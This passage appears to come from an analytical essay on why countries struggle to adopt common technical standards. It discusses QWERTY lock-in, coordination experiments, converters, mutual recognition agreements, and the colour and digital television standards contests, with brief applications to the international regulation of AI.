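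Dvorak's supporters dispute this. *The Dvorak Keyboard* cites Dvorak's own figure that the Navy typists needed an average of only 52 hours to regain their old speed, about half the time Strong's typists needed. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports the complaint that Liebowitz and Margolis left out inconvenient facts about Strong. Old experiments with between ten and eighteen typists in each group cannot settle whether Dvorak has a small advantage. But they give very little support to the claim that retraining pays for itself in ten days, and David's case for a large avoidable error relied on that claim.

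Scholars also disagree about how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that it beat real competitors, because they found newspaper reports of typing contests in which rival machines did well. In an 1889 demonstration, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, go further and argue that the layout was a deliberate and efficient design rather than an accident. Even if some people at the time knew of a better keyboard, that would not prove the error avoidable. *QWERTY in the Long Run* (Organizations and Markets, 2009) points out that one would still have to show that another institution could have chosen better with the knowledge then available.

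The dispute over keyboard layouts matters less for national standards than its fame suggests. A computer user can change the layout in the settings and start practising alone. Few have done so, which suggests that for most people the gain does not justify the retraining. A country's gain from changing its railway gauge or test methods, however, depends on what other countries do. David was also more cautious than many who cite him, and wrote that his story "does not establish how much of the world works this way".

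### Groups in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter can decide which standard is better, a question that stays open to dispute in historical cases. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) gave groups of subjects a choice between a better and a worse platform. Each market had four subjects, two of one type and two of another, much like buyers and sellers. Subjects earned more when the opposite type joined their platform, and less when a competitor of the same type did. Everyone had to use the worse platform for the first five of fifteen periods. For the last ten they could choose, but they could not talk to each other.

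In one version of the experiment, each subject earned 7 points a period, after access fees, if all four used the old platform and 9 if all four used the new one. Anyone who moved alone earned 1. In theory, the group could settle on either platform, and a cautious group might never leave the old one. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes a summary saying that the subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty repetitions. HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, reported the result as showing that the market always goes to the superior platform, but a four-person game is not enough evidence for that claim.

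Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, tested how robust the finding was, using Hossain and Morgan's program files and 108 students at a Norwegian business school. With the original payoffs, they got nearly the same result. In the version just described, more than 80 percent of subjects chose the better platform from about the eighth period on, whenever they were free to choose.

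Heggedal and Helland then changed one payoff. A subject who stayed on the old platform with both members of the opposite type while the competitor left now earned 19 points instead of 8. This should not affect a calculating player, because staying was already the best choice in that situation, and nobody is in it once all four have settled on the same platform. But coordination collapsed, and fewer than 30 percent chose the better platform in the last ten periods. Heggedal and Helland attribute this to a simple kind of learning, in which people repeat choices that once earned them a lot. They also found, contrary to the earlier experiments, that a head start for the worse platform reduced later coordination on the better one. A firm that keeps to an old national standard after its competitor has left may enjoy a similar windfall and be just as reluctant to give it up.

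Groups do worse in some other coordination games. Heggedal and Helland note that failures are common in games where payoffs depend on, for example, the lowest choice anyone in the group makes. Suppose ten regulators contribute to a shared test that is only as good as the weakest contribution. If each is 95 percent sure that any other regulator will do its part, the chance that all nine others will is 0.95^9, or about 63 percent. Suppose also that full effort brings 10 if everyone makes it and nothing otherwise, minus 4 for the effort itself, while doing nothing brings a safe 3. Full effort is then worth only 0.63 × 10 − 4 = 2.3 on average, so a careful regulator does nothing. If the reward for joint success rises to 12, full effort is worth about 3.6 and the same regulator takes part. A fairly small incentive can therefore get a group to coordinate, provided its members are not too pessimistic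 about one another.

None of the platform experiments described so far charged subjects for switching, so they test coordination without an installed base. Ballard and Boosey add a switching cost in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*. Two players try to find compatible platforms without knowing at first whether their current ones work together. The model predicts that players will stay put while they are optimistic about compatibility and switch more often as they become pessimistic, but less often when switching is expensive. Subjects mostly behaved this way, though they tended to switch too seldom when they had good reason to believe their platforms were incompatible.

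Laboratory experiments with students can disprove general claims, but they cannot show how often states will succeed in moving to a better standard. Hossain and Morgan's subjects moved to the better platform, so a head start and network effects are not enough to trap every group. Heggedal and Helland's subjects did not, which shows that groups do not always find the better platform. The students risked only a few points by switching and could go back the next period. They were also few, had equal weight, and could read in a table which platform had higher payoffs. Governments can talk and sign treaties, which should help them, but their conversions take years and they often disagree about which standard is better.

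### Repair without an owner

The market remedies depend on property, contracts and courts. Governments have no owner above them who could impose a common standard and keep the savings. In an encyclopedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) accordingly limit their claim to private markets, where they find no empirical support for lock-in to inferior outcomes. They add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

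Firms can profit from repairing costly divergence in ways that governments cannot. A minister who removes a costly difference between two countries' rules cannot keep a share of what exporters save. Voters may object to paying a foreign government to change its laws, and the foreign government may take the money and delay the change. When several countries would benefit, each can leave the payment to the others. If five countries would each gain 20 when a sixth converts, and conversion costs the sixth 60, the five could cover the cost by paying 12 each. But each would rather pay nothing and let the other four pay 15 each.

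Liebowitz and Margolis cite Williamson's point that the parties to a political bargain may deliberately make it costly to change so that everyone has to keep to it. A legislature may have this aim when it writes a detailed test into a statute instead of leaving it to an agency. The high conversion cost is then part of the bargain, and anyone who offers to pay it is asking the parties to reopen what they agreed.

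Defenders of the repair argument can reply that governments have substitutes for an owner and for cash. One country can accept another's standard in return for lower tariffs or some other concession that its voters value. A large state can sponsor a standard by paying for laboratories and training abroad, then recoup the cost through its exports. Companies that sell in both countries pay for the mismatch every year, so they have reason to lobby both governments and do much of the technical work. In 1865, states replaced their overlapping telegraph conventions with a single one, although no authority stood above them.

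These substitutes work best when a few parties would gain a lot and know it. A manufacturer that tests every product twice can see in its accounts what the difference between standards costs. But the benefit of a common safety standard may be accidents prevented among millions of people in many countries, none of whom will know they were spared. The total benefit may be large, but nobody can collect enough of it to pay for the conversion.

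## The case that converters and mutual recognition are enough

Supporters of converters and mutual recognition think governments spend too much effort on making standards identical, because countries can get most of the benefit of a common standard by connecting their systems where they meet. A country that keeps its own standard also avoids the cost of switching, and nobody has to persuade other governments to share that cost.

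*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) explains why converters are attractive. No single party bears the full cost of switching, and whoever gains from the connection can pay for it. The two sides avoid a long argument about whose standard is better, since each only has to publish its specification and let the other build to it. Users can also adopt both standards, as shops do when they accept several brands of payment card.

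### The rotary converter

In the 1880s Edison's companies supplied American city districts with direct current, which flows one way. Edison chose a low voltage for safety, but at that voltage, sending current more than about a mile took too much copper to be worthwhile. Alternating current, which reverses direction at regular intervals, could travel at high voltage and be stepped down on arrival. But trams and lifts ran on direct-current motors, and many city centres already had Edison's wiring.

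The rotary converter, patented by Bradley in 1887, could turn alternating current into direct current and vice versa. Berg (1988), in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, cites it as an example of what the economists Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn call a gateway technology, which connects otherwise isolated parts of a system. The converter let utilities generate alternating current in bulk at a large station outside the city and convert it for the lights and motors their customers already owned. The biggest customers of the Niagara Falls power station converted its alternating current into direct current for trams. Mixed systems like these were the main form of electricity supply in the early twentieth century.

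The converter worked equally well in both directions, but it helped alternating current much more than direct current. *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991), a French version of work first published in 1988, examines how the converter helped alternating current expand and displace direct current in American power supply between about 1890 and 1910. The change was gradual, and direct current still ran trams and supplied many city centres just before the First World War.

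This history only partly supports the case that converters are enough. With the converter, utilities did not have to replace everything at once, which weakened the constraint Puffert described, that every new part must match the old parts still in service. But the converter gave utilities a cheap way to move towards one of the two systems, rather than keeping both in use permanently.

### When a converter delays agreement

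Converters can also prevent agreement on a common standard, because people may put up with a converter that is cheap and just good enough. Many converters work imperfectly. In the early 1990s Motorola, IBM and Apple introduced the PowerPC, a processor expected to outrun Intel's best chip, but when it ran Intel software through a converter, it was no faster than a basic version of Intel's older 486.

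Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, modelled markets in which buyers choose between incompatible technologies and can also buy converters. Such markets often work badly without converters, but Farrell and Saloner found that converters "can actually make matters worse". Choi (1995), in *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process*, explains that in their model converters can leave users with less compatibility than they would have had without them.

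For example, suppose two countries would each gain 8 from full compatibility, and the second can achieve it by adopting the first one's standard at a cost of 6. The second country converts because it ends up 2 better off, and the joint gain is 10. Now suppose it can instead buy a converter for 2, which gives both countries 60 percent of the benefit. The second country then gains 4.8 − 2 = 2.8 by keeping its old standard, so it prefers the converter. But the first country now gains only 4.8 instead of 8, a loss the second has no reason to count, and the joint gain falls to 7.6. A side payment would solve the problem. If the first country paid 1 towards conversion, both would be better off than with the converter.

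Choi studied how long users of an old technology wait to buy a converter to a new one, when the converter benefits users of both. Suppose a converter costs 1,000 dollars, the interest rate is 5 percent, and each user it reaches on the new network is worth 1 dollar a year to its owner. Delaying the purchase saves 50 dollars a year in interest, so users of the old technology wait until the new network has 50 members. If it gains ten members a year, they wait five years. But users of the new technology also benefit from each converter, and in Choi's model the best wait for the two groups together is exactly half as long, or two and a half years. If the converter helped only its owner, users of the old technology would buy at the best time.

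The wrong group may also end up paying for the converters. If the old network is large enough when the new technology appears, newcomers buy them, and keep buying them even after their own network becomes the larger one. A country that regulates AI late may be in a similar position if it must translate its rules into those of a big early regulator.

A later model, in *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, is more favourable to converters. In it, rival firms agree to supply them cheaply unless network effects are very large, partly because compatibility makes the firms compete less on price. Society is also better off under some conditions. In these models, whether converters help or hinder agreement therefore depends on how well the converter works, who pays for it and how much the other side loses from an imperfect connection.

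Firms and governments may also try to block converters. Farrell and Simcoe describe how Atari built a converter that let its customers play Nintendo games, and how Nintendo stopped it by asserting intellectual property in an encryption chip inside each game. Farrell and Saloner found that the only supplier of one technology may gain by making conversion expensive. Farrell and Klemperer think firms, especially dominant ones, probably choose incompatibility too often, and they favour policies that encourage compatibility. A government can obstruct converters by, for example, keeping its test procedures secret or changing its reporting forms every few months.

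### Paying once or paying every time

Conversion has a large one-time cost, whereas a converter may cost something every time someone uses it. Railways that swap the wheel assemblies under their wagons at a change of gauge pay for each swap, though those that lay track for two gauges pay much of the cost in advance.

Suppose introducing a common safety test would cost two countries 100 million dollars, and translating a test report from one system to the other costs 2,000 dollars. At 5 percent, interest on the 100 million is 5 million dollars a year, enough to translate 2,500 reports. If the countries expect always to exchange fewer reports than that each year, they should keep both tests. If the number of reports grows by 3 percent a year, the break-even point falls to 1,000 reports in the first year, because the later savings are larger.

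The expected life of the standard also matters. If both tests will be obsolete in ten years and the number of reports stays constant, the countries need about 6,500 reports a year to justify the conversion. This is a good argument for translation where test methods change quickly, but a poor one for something like railway gauge, which may last for centuries.

Translation can also make a system less reliable. Farrell and Simcoe note that a common standard may be better than converters where people use a connection heavily and its performance matters. Most computer operating systems, for example, use separate programs called device drivers to communicate with printers and keyboards, and many people believe these drivers are the most common cause of system failures. In safety regulation, a mistranslated result could similarly let a dangerous product onto the market.

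Some results cannot be converted from one country's standard to another's. Suppose one country gives an AI model ten attempts at a hacking task, while another gives it a hundred. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has a 60 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, but less than a 1 percent chance of failing a hundred times in a row. A regulator who learns that a model failed all ten attempts therefore still knows little about how it would do in a hundred, and someone has to run the other ninety to find out.

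### Ten regimes and a common reference

Translating between national frameworks gets more complicated as more countries take part. If ten countries want a crosswalk between every pair of frameworks, they need 45 (10 × 9/2). If each instead maps its framework to a common hub, they need only ten mappings. When one of the ten revises its rules, experts must update nine crosswalks without a hub, but only one mapping with it. Adding an eleventh country would take ten new crosswalks without a hub, or one new mapping with it.

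The Internet works in much the same way. Farrell and Simcoe observe that its core protocols arguably act as a converter between different kinds of machines and networks, which can all communicate if they use those protocols. The machines can differ in other respects, but they share a standard at the point where they connect. Countries that use a hub have likewise harmonised something, even if only a common set of definitions and a form for recording results.

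Translating through a hub can also lose more information than translating directly. If each mapping preserves 90 percent of the requirements accurately, and the errors are independent, only 81 percent remain accurate after mapping one country's framework to the hub and then to another's. A hub must also be detailed enough for its most demanding user. If it records only that a product passed, a country that wants to know the number of attempts or the examiners' grading rules still has to ask. Both problems apply to crosswalks for AI rules as much as to any others.

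By the late 1980s, suppliers were selling chips that translated between the North American and British systems for showing text and pictures on a television screen. In a study of telecommunications, Berg concluded that unanimous agreement on a standard is not crucial when converters are cheap, and that committees might do better to specify families of standards and leave other firms to build the connections. He added that describing a standard completely may matter as much as choosing the right one, because people who build a converter need to know exactly what they are connecting. But he also warned that converters can reduce the incentive to standardise.

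If ten countries choose one of their own frameworks as the hub, they need only nine mappings. The country that owns the hub has no translation to do and can change it to suit itself. Other countries may prefer a neutral hub, even though it requires a tenth mapping and somebody has to maintain it.

### Accepting another country's tests

Mutual recognition saves more when it covers rules as well as tests. If countries accept only each other's tests, a laboratory in Lyon can certify that a radio meets American requirements, so the exporter doesn't have to use a second laboratory. If they also accept each other's rules, the exporter can build a radio to French requirements and sell it unchanged in America, without the cost of a second design.

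Either kind of mutual recognition requires a good deal of trust. If countries accept each other's rules, the rules must have comparable aims. A country that tests child car seats for side impacts will not want to accept seats from one that tests only for frontal crashes. The WTO agreement lets a country ask for evidence that a foreign laboratory is competent, but the laboratory must also be independent of the manufacturers who pay it. The importing country needs a right to audit the laboratory and to stop accepting its certificates if it does bad work. The countries must also settle who is liable when a certified product injures someone. Otherwise the manufacturer may blame the laboratory, and the laboratory may blame the foreign regulator, when the injured family's own regulator never looked at the product.

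### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The EU and the United States tried mutual recognition in six sectors. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) has annexes on telecommunication equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational craft, manufacturing practice for medicines, and medical devices. The medical devices annex fills 65 of the annexes' 143 pages. For most of the products it covered, the agreement let each side's laboratories test against the other side's rules without changing those rules.

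The preamble of the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* requires foreign tests to offer as much assurance as a party's own procedures. The EU's published text, the *Agreement on mutual recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1999), therefore covers who may designate testing bodies, how to monitor and suspend them, and what happens when the rules change. It also provides for joint committees and a transitional period.

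The annexes on telecommunications, electromagnetic compatibility and recreational craft came into use. The American telecommunications regulator was already starting to let domestic private bodies certify equipment, so accepting European ones was a fairly small change.

The 1998 agreement's annex on electrical safety did not work. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which accredits the laboratories that test electrical products for American workplaces, wanted to assess European laboratories itself instead of relying on European governments to designate them. Years later the think tank ECIPE, in *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, proposed expanding the agreement to cover machinery and electrical equipment.

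The annex on medical devices never came fully into operation either. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether riskier devices may go on sale, while in Europe private organisations called notified bodies certify them. ECIPE's *Addressing the Regulatory Divergences in the Medical Devices Sector* (2016) traces such differences to countries' political histories and regulatory traditions. Consumer groups opposed the annex on principle. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a coalition of European and American consumer organisations, called it unacceptable to hand a domestic regulator's duties to private bodies abroad.

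The medicines annex, which covered factory inspections, failed at first and succeeded much later. Its three-year transition ended without the FDA accepting the European inspectorates as equivalent. Work resumed after a 2012 US law gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014, FDA staff observed the audits in which EU countries check one another's inspectorates. The two sides agreed a revised annex in 2017, and the FDA then recognised the inspectorates country by country as it finished assessing them. It recognised the last of the 28 in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement.

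Factory inspections were promising for mutual recognition because both sides were checking for much the same things, such as clean equipment and accurate records. Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve. TACD reported in 2001 that EU regulators had conceded that mutual recognition should never apply to such decisions. For AI, a government may similarly find it easier to accept a foreign institute's test results than its decision to let a company release a model.

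The agreement is mixed evidence for the claim that recognition is enough. It shows that countries can save on duplicate testing without making their rules the same. But it also shows that signing an agreement doesn't make regulators trust each other. In medicines, building that trust took two decades and a separate assessment of every inspectorate.

### Cassis de Dijon

Recognition inside the EU goes further, and a court enforces it. In the 1970s a German company wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 percent alcohol, but German law required fruit liqueurs to have at least 25 percent. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep the liqueur out on this ground. A product lawfully made and sold in one member state may generally be sold in the others, unless the importing state can justify a restriction, for example to protect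 public health or consumers.

Germany had argued that a minimum alcohol content protected health and prevented unfair competition. The court found that a label stating the alcohol content would inform buyers well enough. It could weigh the purpose of a national rule against its effect on trade and bind a government that disagreed. The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States had no such court. When American agencies were unwilling to accept European testers, the joint committees could discuss the problem but could not overrule the agencies.

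The Cassis rule also operates within a large body of shared law. EU countries have common legislation for many products with serious safety risks, including medicines, and the rule matters most where such legislation is absent. It therefore shows how far recognition can go among countries that already share a court and many rules, but it is weak evidence that countries without them could do the same.

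### The weakest tester

Germany also told the court that if every state had to accept every other state's liqueurs, the lowest alcohol content allowed anywhere would become the standard everywhere. This hardly matters for liqueurs, because buyers can read the label, but it matters much more for products whose danger buyers cannot judge. A firm with a doubtful product could take it to the most lenient tester and sell it in every country that accepts the certificate. TACD warned that looser oversight would make it easier for industry to evade regulation.

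Suppose ten countries recognise one another's laboratories. Nine laboratories find a certain dangerous fault 95 percent of the time, and the tenth finds it 60 percent of the time. If manufacturers choose laboratories at random, a faulty product has an 8.5 percent chance of getting through. If every manufacturer of a faulty product chooses the tenth laboratory, the chance is 40 percent. The average quality of the laboratories is the same in both cases, but in the second case protection depends only on the tenth laboratory.

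Common minimum levels can prevent most of this. The ten countries could require every laboratory to find the fault at least 90 percent of the time, check this by sending the laboratories products with known faults, and suspend any that fall short. A manufacturer that shopped around would then have at most a 10 percent chance of getting a faulty product through. Countries could still set stricter rules for their own laboratories. The monitoring and suspension provisions in the 1998 agreement served a similar purpose, and governments that recognise one another's security certificates for computer products also need a way to check the certifiers.

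TACD also argued that recognition agreements can tie the parties' rules together and make them harder to improve. Minimum levels do not remove this problem. If one country raises its safety level, it may have to renegotiate with every partner whose certificates it accepts, or keep accepting products that no longer meet its own rules. The agreement then adds to the installed base that makes standards hard to change. Countries can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how to revise the minimum, but only if they want roughly the same revisions.

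A common minimum is also a form of harmonisation. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's certificates for some marine equipment. This was possible largely because both already followed the safety conventions of the International Maritime Organization. Recognition can spare countries from agreeing on every detail, but where the risks are serious they still have to agree on a minimum level of safety.

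## The case that conflicting interests matter more than conversion costs

Countries that have built nothing yet can still fail to agree on a common standard, because each wants the others to adopt its own. The country whose standard wins keeps its designs, and its firms may collect patent fees and sell abroad without changing their products. Political scientists who study standards therefore start by asking who would gain from each possible agreement. On this view, the installed base matters partly because it gives its owners a reason to defend the standard they already use.

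### A game with two good outcomes

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states negotiating over communications disagreed about which of several efficient arrangements to choose, and were not trapped in an arrangement they all disliked. Efficient arrangements lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

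Suppose Arland prefers standard A and Bergland prefers standard B. *The Economics of Networks* presents a similar game for two firms, each of which earns more when its own standard wins. The payoffs to the two countries are as follows:

| Outcome | Arland | Bergland |
|---|---|---|
| Both build to A from the start | 4 | 2 |
| Both build to B from the start | 2 | 4 |
| Each keeps its own standard | 1 | 1 |
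| Bergland converts to A at a cost of 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The same, and Arland pays Bergland 2 | 2 | 2 |

Before either country has built anything, both do better with any common standard than with separate ones, but each has a reason to hold out for its own. Suppose they choose at the same moment, and each expects the other to insist on its own standard three times in four. Arland then earns an average of 4 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1.75 by insisting and 2 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 1.75 by giving way, so neither country gains by giving way more often. If both insist three times in four, they end up with different standards in 10 cases out of 16, and each does worse on average than if it had accepted the other's standard.

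Now suppose each country has already built to its own standard, and converting costs 2. Bergland would get 2 − 2 = 0 by moving to A, so it keeps its own standard, which gives it 1. But Arland would gain 3 if Bergland moved, so a side payment from Arland of between 1 and 3 would leave both better off.

The conflict of interest makes the installed base harder to overcome. If either common standard were worth 3 to each country, Bergland would convert without payment at any cost below 2. With the payoffs in the table, it will do so only at a cost below 1. In both cases conversion is worthwhile for the two countries together at any cost below 4, so the conflict widens the range of costs at which conversion is worthwhile but requires a payment.

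A powerful country may be able to avoid paying. If Arland can shut Bergland's products out of its market, keeping separate standards is worth −1 to Bergland instead of 1, so Bergland will convert and accept 0. Krasner found that national power decided the outcome in communications. States created common rules for the radio spectrum, where no state could decide alone how the benefits were divided, and the rules changed as power shifted. They created none for broadcasting across borders or for observing other countries by satellite, where power was unequal and states disagreed on basic principles.

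### Markets and committees

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, treats the size of a country's market as a main source of this power. Writing in Cato Unbound (2007), he named the United States and the European Union as the governments whose rules others would follow. He argued that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. When they disagree, he expects either rival standards in separate spheres of influence or "sham standards", which governments adopt but barely enforce. He has since added China to the great powers. Conversion costs also matter in his theory, because great powers have no reason to agree on a common rule if adjusting to it would cost them more than they would gain. Ann Florini, replying in Cato Unbound (2007), thought he had a useful point but badly overstated it by giving companies, campaigners and smaller states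 no real influence.

Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, found a less obvious source of advantage, which is having a national standards system that works like the international one. Most international product standards come from two private bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Each country has one member in each body, and a draft becomes harder to change at every stage. Countries with a similar system at home hear of drafts early and arrive with a single position. European countries usually have one national standards body, whereas the United States has several hundred, which compete with one another and share what they learn only with their own members. Mattli and Büthe consider Europe's advantage largely accidental.

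Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, tested this with a 2001–2002 survey that drew 1,385 responses from manufacturers in the United States and four European countries. Some 93 percent of the European firms thought standards should be developed primarily at the international level, compared with 52 percent of the American firms. Some 83 percent of European firms typically knew about a draft standard by the last stage at which firms could influence it, compared with fewer than 70 percent of American firms. Since the United States and Europe had similar economic power, Büthe and Mattli conclude that economic power cannot explain the difference. But the firms were reporting their own experience of private committees, and Büthe and Mattli accept that military and economic resources may still decide bargains between governments.

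The survey also links conversion costs to conflict. Firms that faced higher switching costs if a draft passed unchanged were more likely to help write it. The installed base therefore makes a common standard expensive and brings the firms with the most to lose into the negotiations. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation that uses a new database on ISO's work, likewise finds that political, economic and strategic factors drive international standardisation.

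### Three systems for colour television

Colour television is a useful test because European countries had to choose a system when hardly anybody in Europe owned a colour set.

Countries had already failed to agree on a standard for black-and-white television. *The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets' market in France (1948-1985)* (Gaillard, 2007) describes how the International Radio Consultative Committee (CCIR), the ITU's advisory body for radio and television, tried to get them to agree. After the war, Britain returned to 405-line broadcasting. France chose 819 lines, which gave a sharper picture, and most other countries favoured 625. Meetings in 1948, 1950 and 1951 produced no agreement, and Belgium ended up with four different standards. Wladimir Porché, who directed French broadcasting in the 1950s, wanted the French standard to serve for a time as a "technical bolt" more effective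 than a customs duty.

The United States adopted the NTSC colour system in 1953, and when the CCIR first discussed colour seriously, in 1955, most members expected to use it too. NTSC conveys the hue of each point through the phase of a wave (the timing of its peaks). Disturbances during transmission can shift the phase and turn a face green. Radio-Electronics' *Color Television Systems* (1966) compared NTSC with two European systems that dealt with this problem. SECAM, which the French inventor Henri de France patented in 1956, sends two parts of the colour information on alternate lines, and the receiver stores each part until the other arrives. PAL, which Walter Bruch of the West German firm Telefunken presented in 1962, reverses the phase on alternate lines so that the errors cancel out.

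Electronics (March 1964) reported that a fourth CCIR meeting had come no closer to a choice than the first three. Two days before the next meeting opened in Vienna in 1965, France and the Soviet Union announced that they would cooperate on a system based on SECAM. At the meeting, 22 delegations supported SECAM, 12 PAL and 6 NTSC. In *The Colour War*, Hood (1966) called the hope of agreement at the 1966 meeting in Oslo "fragile".

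At Oslo, 15 delegations preferred the latest version of SECAM and 12 preferred PAL. Three wanted SECAM IV, a Franco-Soviet design closer to the other systems that nobody had yet field-tested. George Brown, an American delegate, described the meeting in *What Happened at Oslo?* (Radio-Electronics, 1967). When the chairman asked whether delegates could change their positions, the West Germans said they would first have to consult five or ten agencies and committees at home, which would take nearly a year. According to Brown, the French suggested that everyone stop other research and spend a year perfecting SECAM IV, and that all countries adopt the existing SECAM if it failed, so France would win either way. The CCIR could only make recommendations, and it recommended no single system.

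### What the governments wanted

French officials put some of their motives in writing. In February 1965 Philippe Olivier, an adviser to the information minister, Alain Peyrefitte, noted that West German factories produced television sets 25 to 30 percent more cheaply than French ones. A common system would put French manufacturers in direct competition with them. In September he explained why France was approaching Moscow. France would commit the Soviet Union to SECAM and use that commitment to win over the other socialist countries, including East Germany. West Germany would then have to follow, breaking up the PAL camp and eliminating NTSC. The Soviet Union and most of its allies chose SECAM, but West Germany did not.

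National pride mattered as well. In 1964 the French computer maker Bull, unable to keep up with IBM, made a deal with the American company General Electric. French officials wanted an independent electronics industry. Peyrefitte said that SECAM, like France's nuclear force, proved the country could meet a challenge.

West German manufacturers at first preferred NTSC, which American broadcasters had already proved in normal use. Bruch won them over partly by promising a licence fee of only 0.3 percent of the invoice price. Telefunken also negotiated a licence for colour picture tubes with Philips, the influential Dutch manufacturer, and Gaillard credits this agreement with moving the Netherlands from NTSC to PAL. The agreement resembles the side payment in the game, except that the money went to a company. Tony Benn, the minister responsible, told Parliament in December 1965 that Britain had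 supported NTSC at Vienna in the hope of general agreement (Hansard, 1965). When none came, Britain reconsidered and eventually chose PAL.

The French "bolt" limited imports for some years. They accounted for only 6 percent of the colour sets sold in France in 1970 and 19 percent in 1976. The SECAM patents also brought in 500 million francs, on research that had cost 100 million. French viewers paid for some of this protection. In 1967, when most sets were still black and white, retail prices in France were 80 percent higher than in West Germany, although the standards were only one of the causes.

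### The engineers' explanation

Herbstreit and Pouliquen (1967), who worked for the CCIR, gave a less political reason for the failure at Oslo. They thought it happened chiefly because none of the systems was overwhelmingly better than the others in performance or cost. An expert group of European broadcasters had similarly found that all three systems gave satisfactory results under the right conditions (*The Work of the E.B.U. Ad-Hoc Group on Colour Television*).

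This explains why technical argument could not settle the matter, but not why nobody gave way. If the systems were almost equally good, a country that adopted a foreign one would have lost little in picture quality. Near equality should make agreement easier for parties that care only about sharing a system, and harder only if they also care whose system it is or if conditions at home favour a particular one.

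Conditions did differ. Frederick Remley, the other American delegate interviewed in Radio-Electronics, explained that most European cable and microwave links could not carry NTSC accurately without rebuilding. That counted against NTSC but did not help anyone choose between PAL and SECAM. EncycloReader attributes the Soviet choice of SECAM to its tolerance of the distortions on the country's very long transmission lines. This may well have influenced Moscow, but it applies poorly to East Germany, a small country where viewers bought decoders to watch neighbouring West Germany's PAL broadcasts in colour. SECAM's supporters were mostly the Soviet Union, eastern Europe and former French colonies, a pattern that fits political ties much better than the length of transmission lines.

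Conversion costs explain the American position more convincingly. Brown said there were at least ten million NTSC sets in the United States, compared with perhaps a few hundred experimental PAL and SECAM receivers. But he worked for RCA, which had a commercial interest in NTSC, so his dismissal of the other countries' choices as political deserves some caution. The French memoranda are better evidence because officials wrote them for their own minister.

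European countries did agree on the number of lines. Viewers in Britain and France had bought millions of sets for 405 and 819 lines, but the CCIR's television group reached a general understanding that colour in Europe would use 625. Both countries opened 625-line services in the 1960s and kept the old ones running for about twenty years while viewers replaced their sets. Yet Europe divided over colour, even though it had almost no colour sets to replace. This contrast is the best evidence from analogue television that interests can matter more than conversion costs. The comparison is imperfect because both countries were adding channels anyway and could spread the change over two decades.

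### Digital television

In the late 1990s broadcasters began to replace analogue television with digital. Viewers would need a new set or a converter box whichever system their country chose, so a common system would have added little to their costs. If the installed base had been the main obstacle to a common system, this would have been the time for countries to agree on one.

Countries again chose different systems for digital terrestrial television, as regions also did for mobile telephones. The United States adopted ATSC in 1996, and European countries standardised DVB-T in 1997. Japan began broadcasting with ISDB-T in 2003, and China adopted its own system, DTMB, in 2006. The ITU described the rival systems in a recommendation instead of choosing one.

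Governments had strong industrial reasons to support their own systems. In 1986 Japan, with American support, proposed its high-definition system to the CCIR as a world standard for producing programmes. European governments blocked it, partly because they feared Japanese manufacturers would take over their market. They paid for a European alternative but abandoned it in 1993. In 2006 Brazil chose a modified version of the Japanese digital system after the American, European and Japanese camps all competed for its support. Japan offered to waive royalties and discussed help with a semiconductor industry, which again looks much like a side payment.

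The systems were also designed for different uses. American broadcasters wanted to send high-definition pictures to rooftop aerials. European broadcasters cared more about fitting several programmes into one channel and using many transmitters on the same frequency. Japan wanted a signal that people could also receive on the move, which also appealed to Brazilian broadcasters. Taiwan chose the American system in 1998 but switched to the European one in 2001, after its broadcasters argued that the European signal worked better indoors and in vehicles. Taiwan depended heavily on the United States, so its switch fits the technical explanation better than the political one.

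Some of the old installed base also remained, because a new system had to fit into existing channels, which were 6, 7 or 8 megahertz wide depending on the country. But the European system could use all three widths, and Taiwan ran it in 6-megahertz channels, the width the Americans also used, so channel widths did not force countries to adopt different systems.

Digital television is evidence against the claim that conversion costs alone keep countries on different standards. It is weaker evidence on whether politics or engineering explains the differences, because each region designed its system around what its own broadcasters and manufacturers wanted. The first three systems also compressed pictures in the same way, which made it easier for manufacturers to build sets for several regions.

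### China's wireless standard

A country that introduces its own standard late faces an installed base that others have built. Wi-Fi was already in use around the world in 2003, when China announced a security standard for wireless networks called WAPI. China had a genuine security reason, because Wi-Fi's original encryption had well-known flaws. But the government planned to make WAPI compulsory from June 2004 and kept the standard's encryption method secret. Foreign manufacturers could obtain it only by working with designated Chinese companies, some of which were potential competitors.

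Three members of the American cabinet wrote to Beijing in March 2004 to object to China's requirement to use WAPI, its own wireless security standard, and Intel said it would not meet the deadline. At trade talks in April, China postponed the requirement indefinitely and agreed to take WAPI to international bodies. In 2006 national members of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission rejected WAPI in favour of an improved Wi-Fi security standard, over China's protests that the process was unfair.

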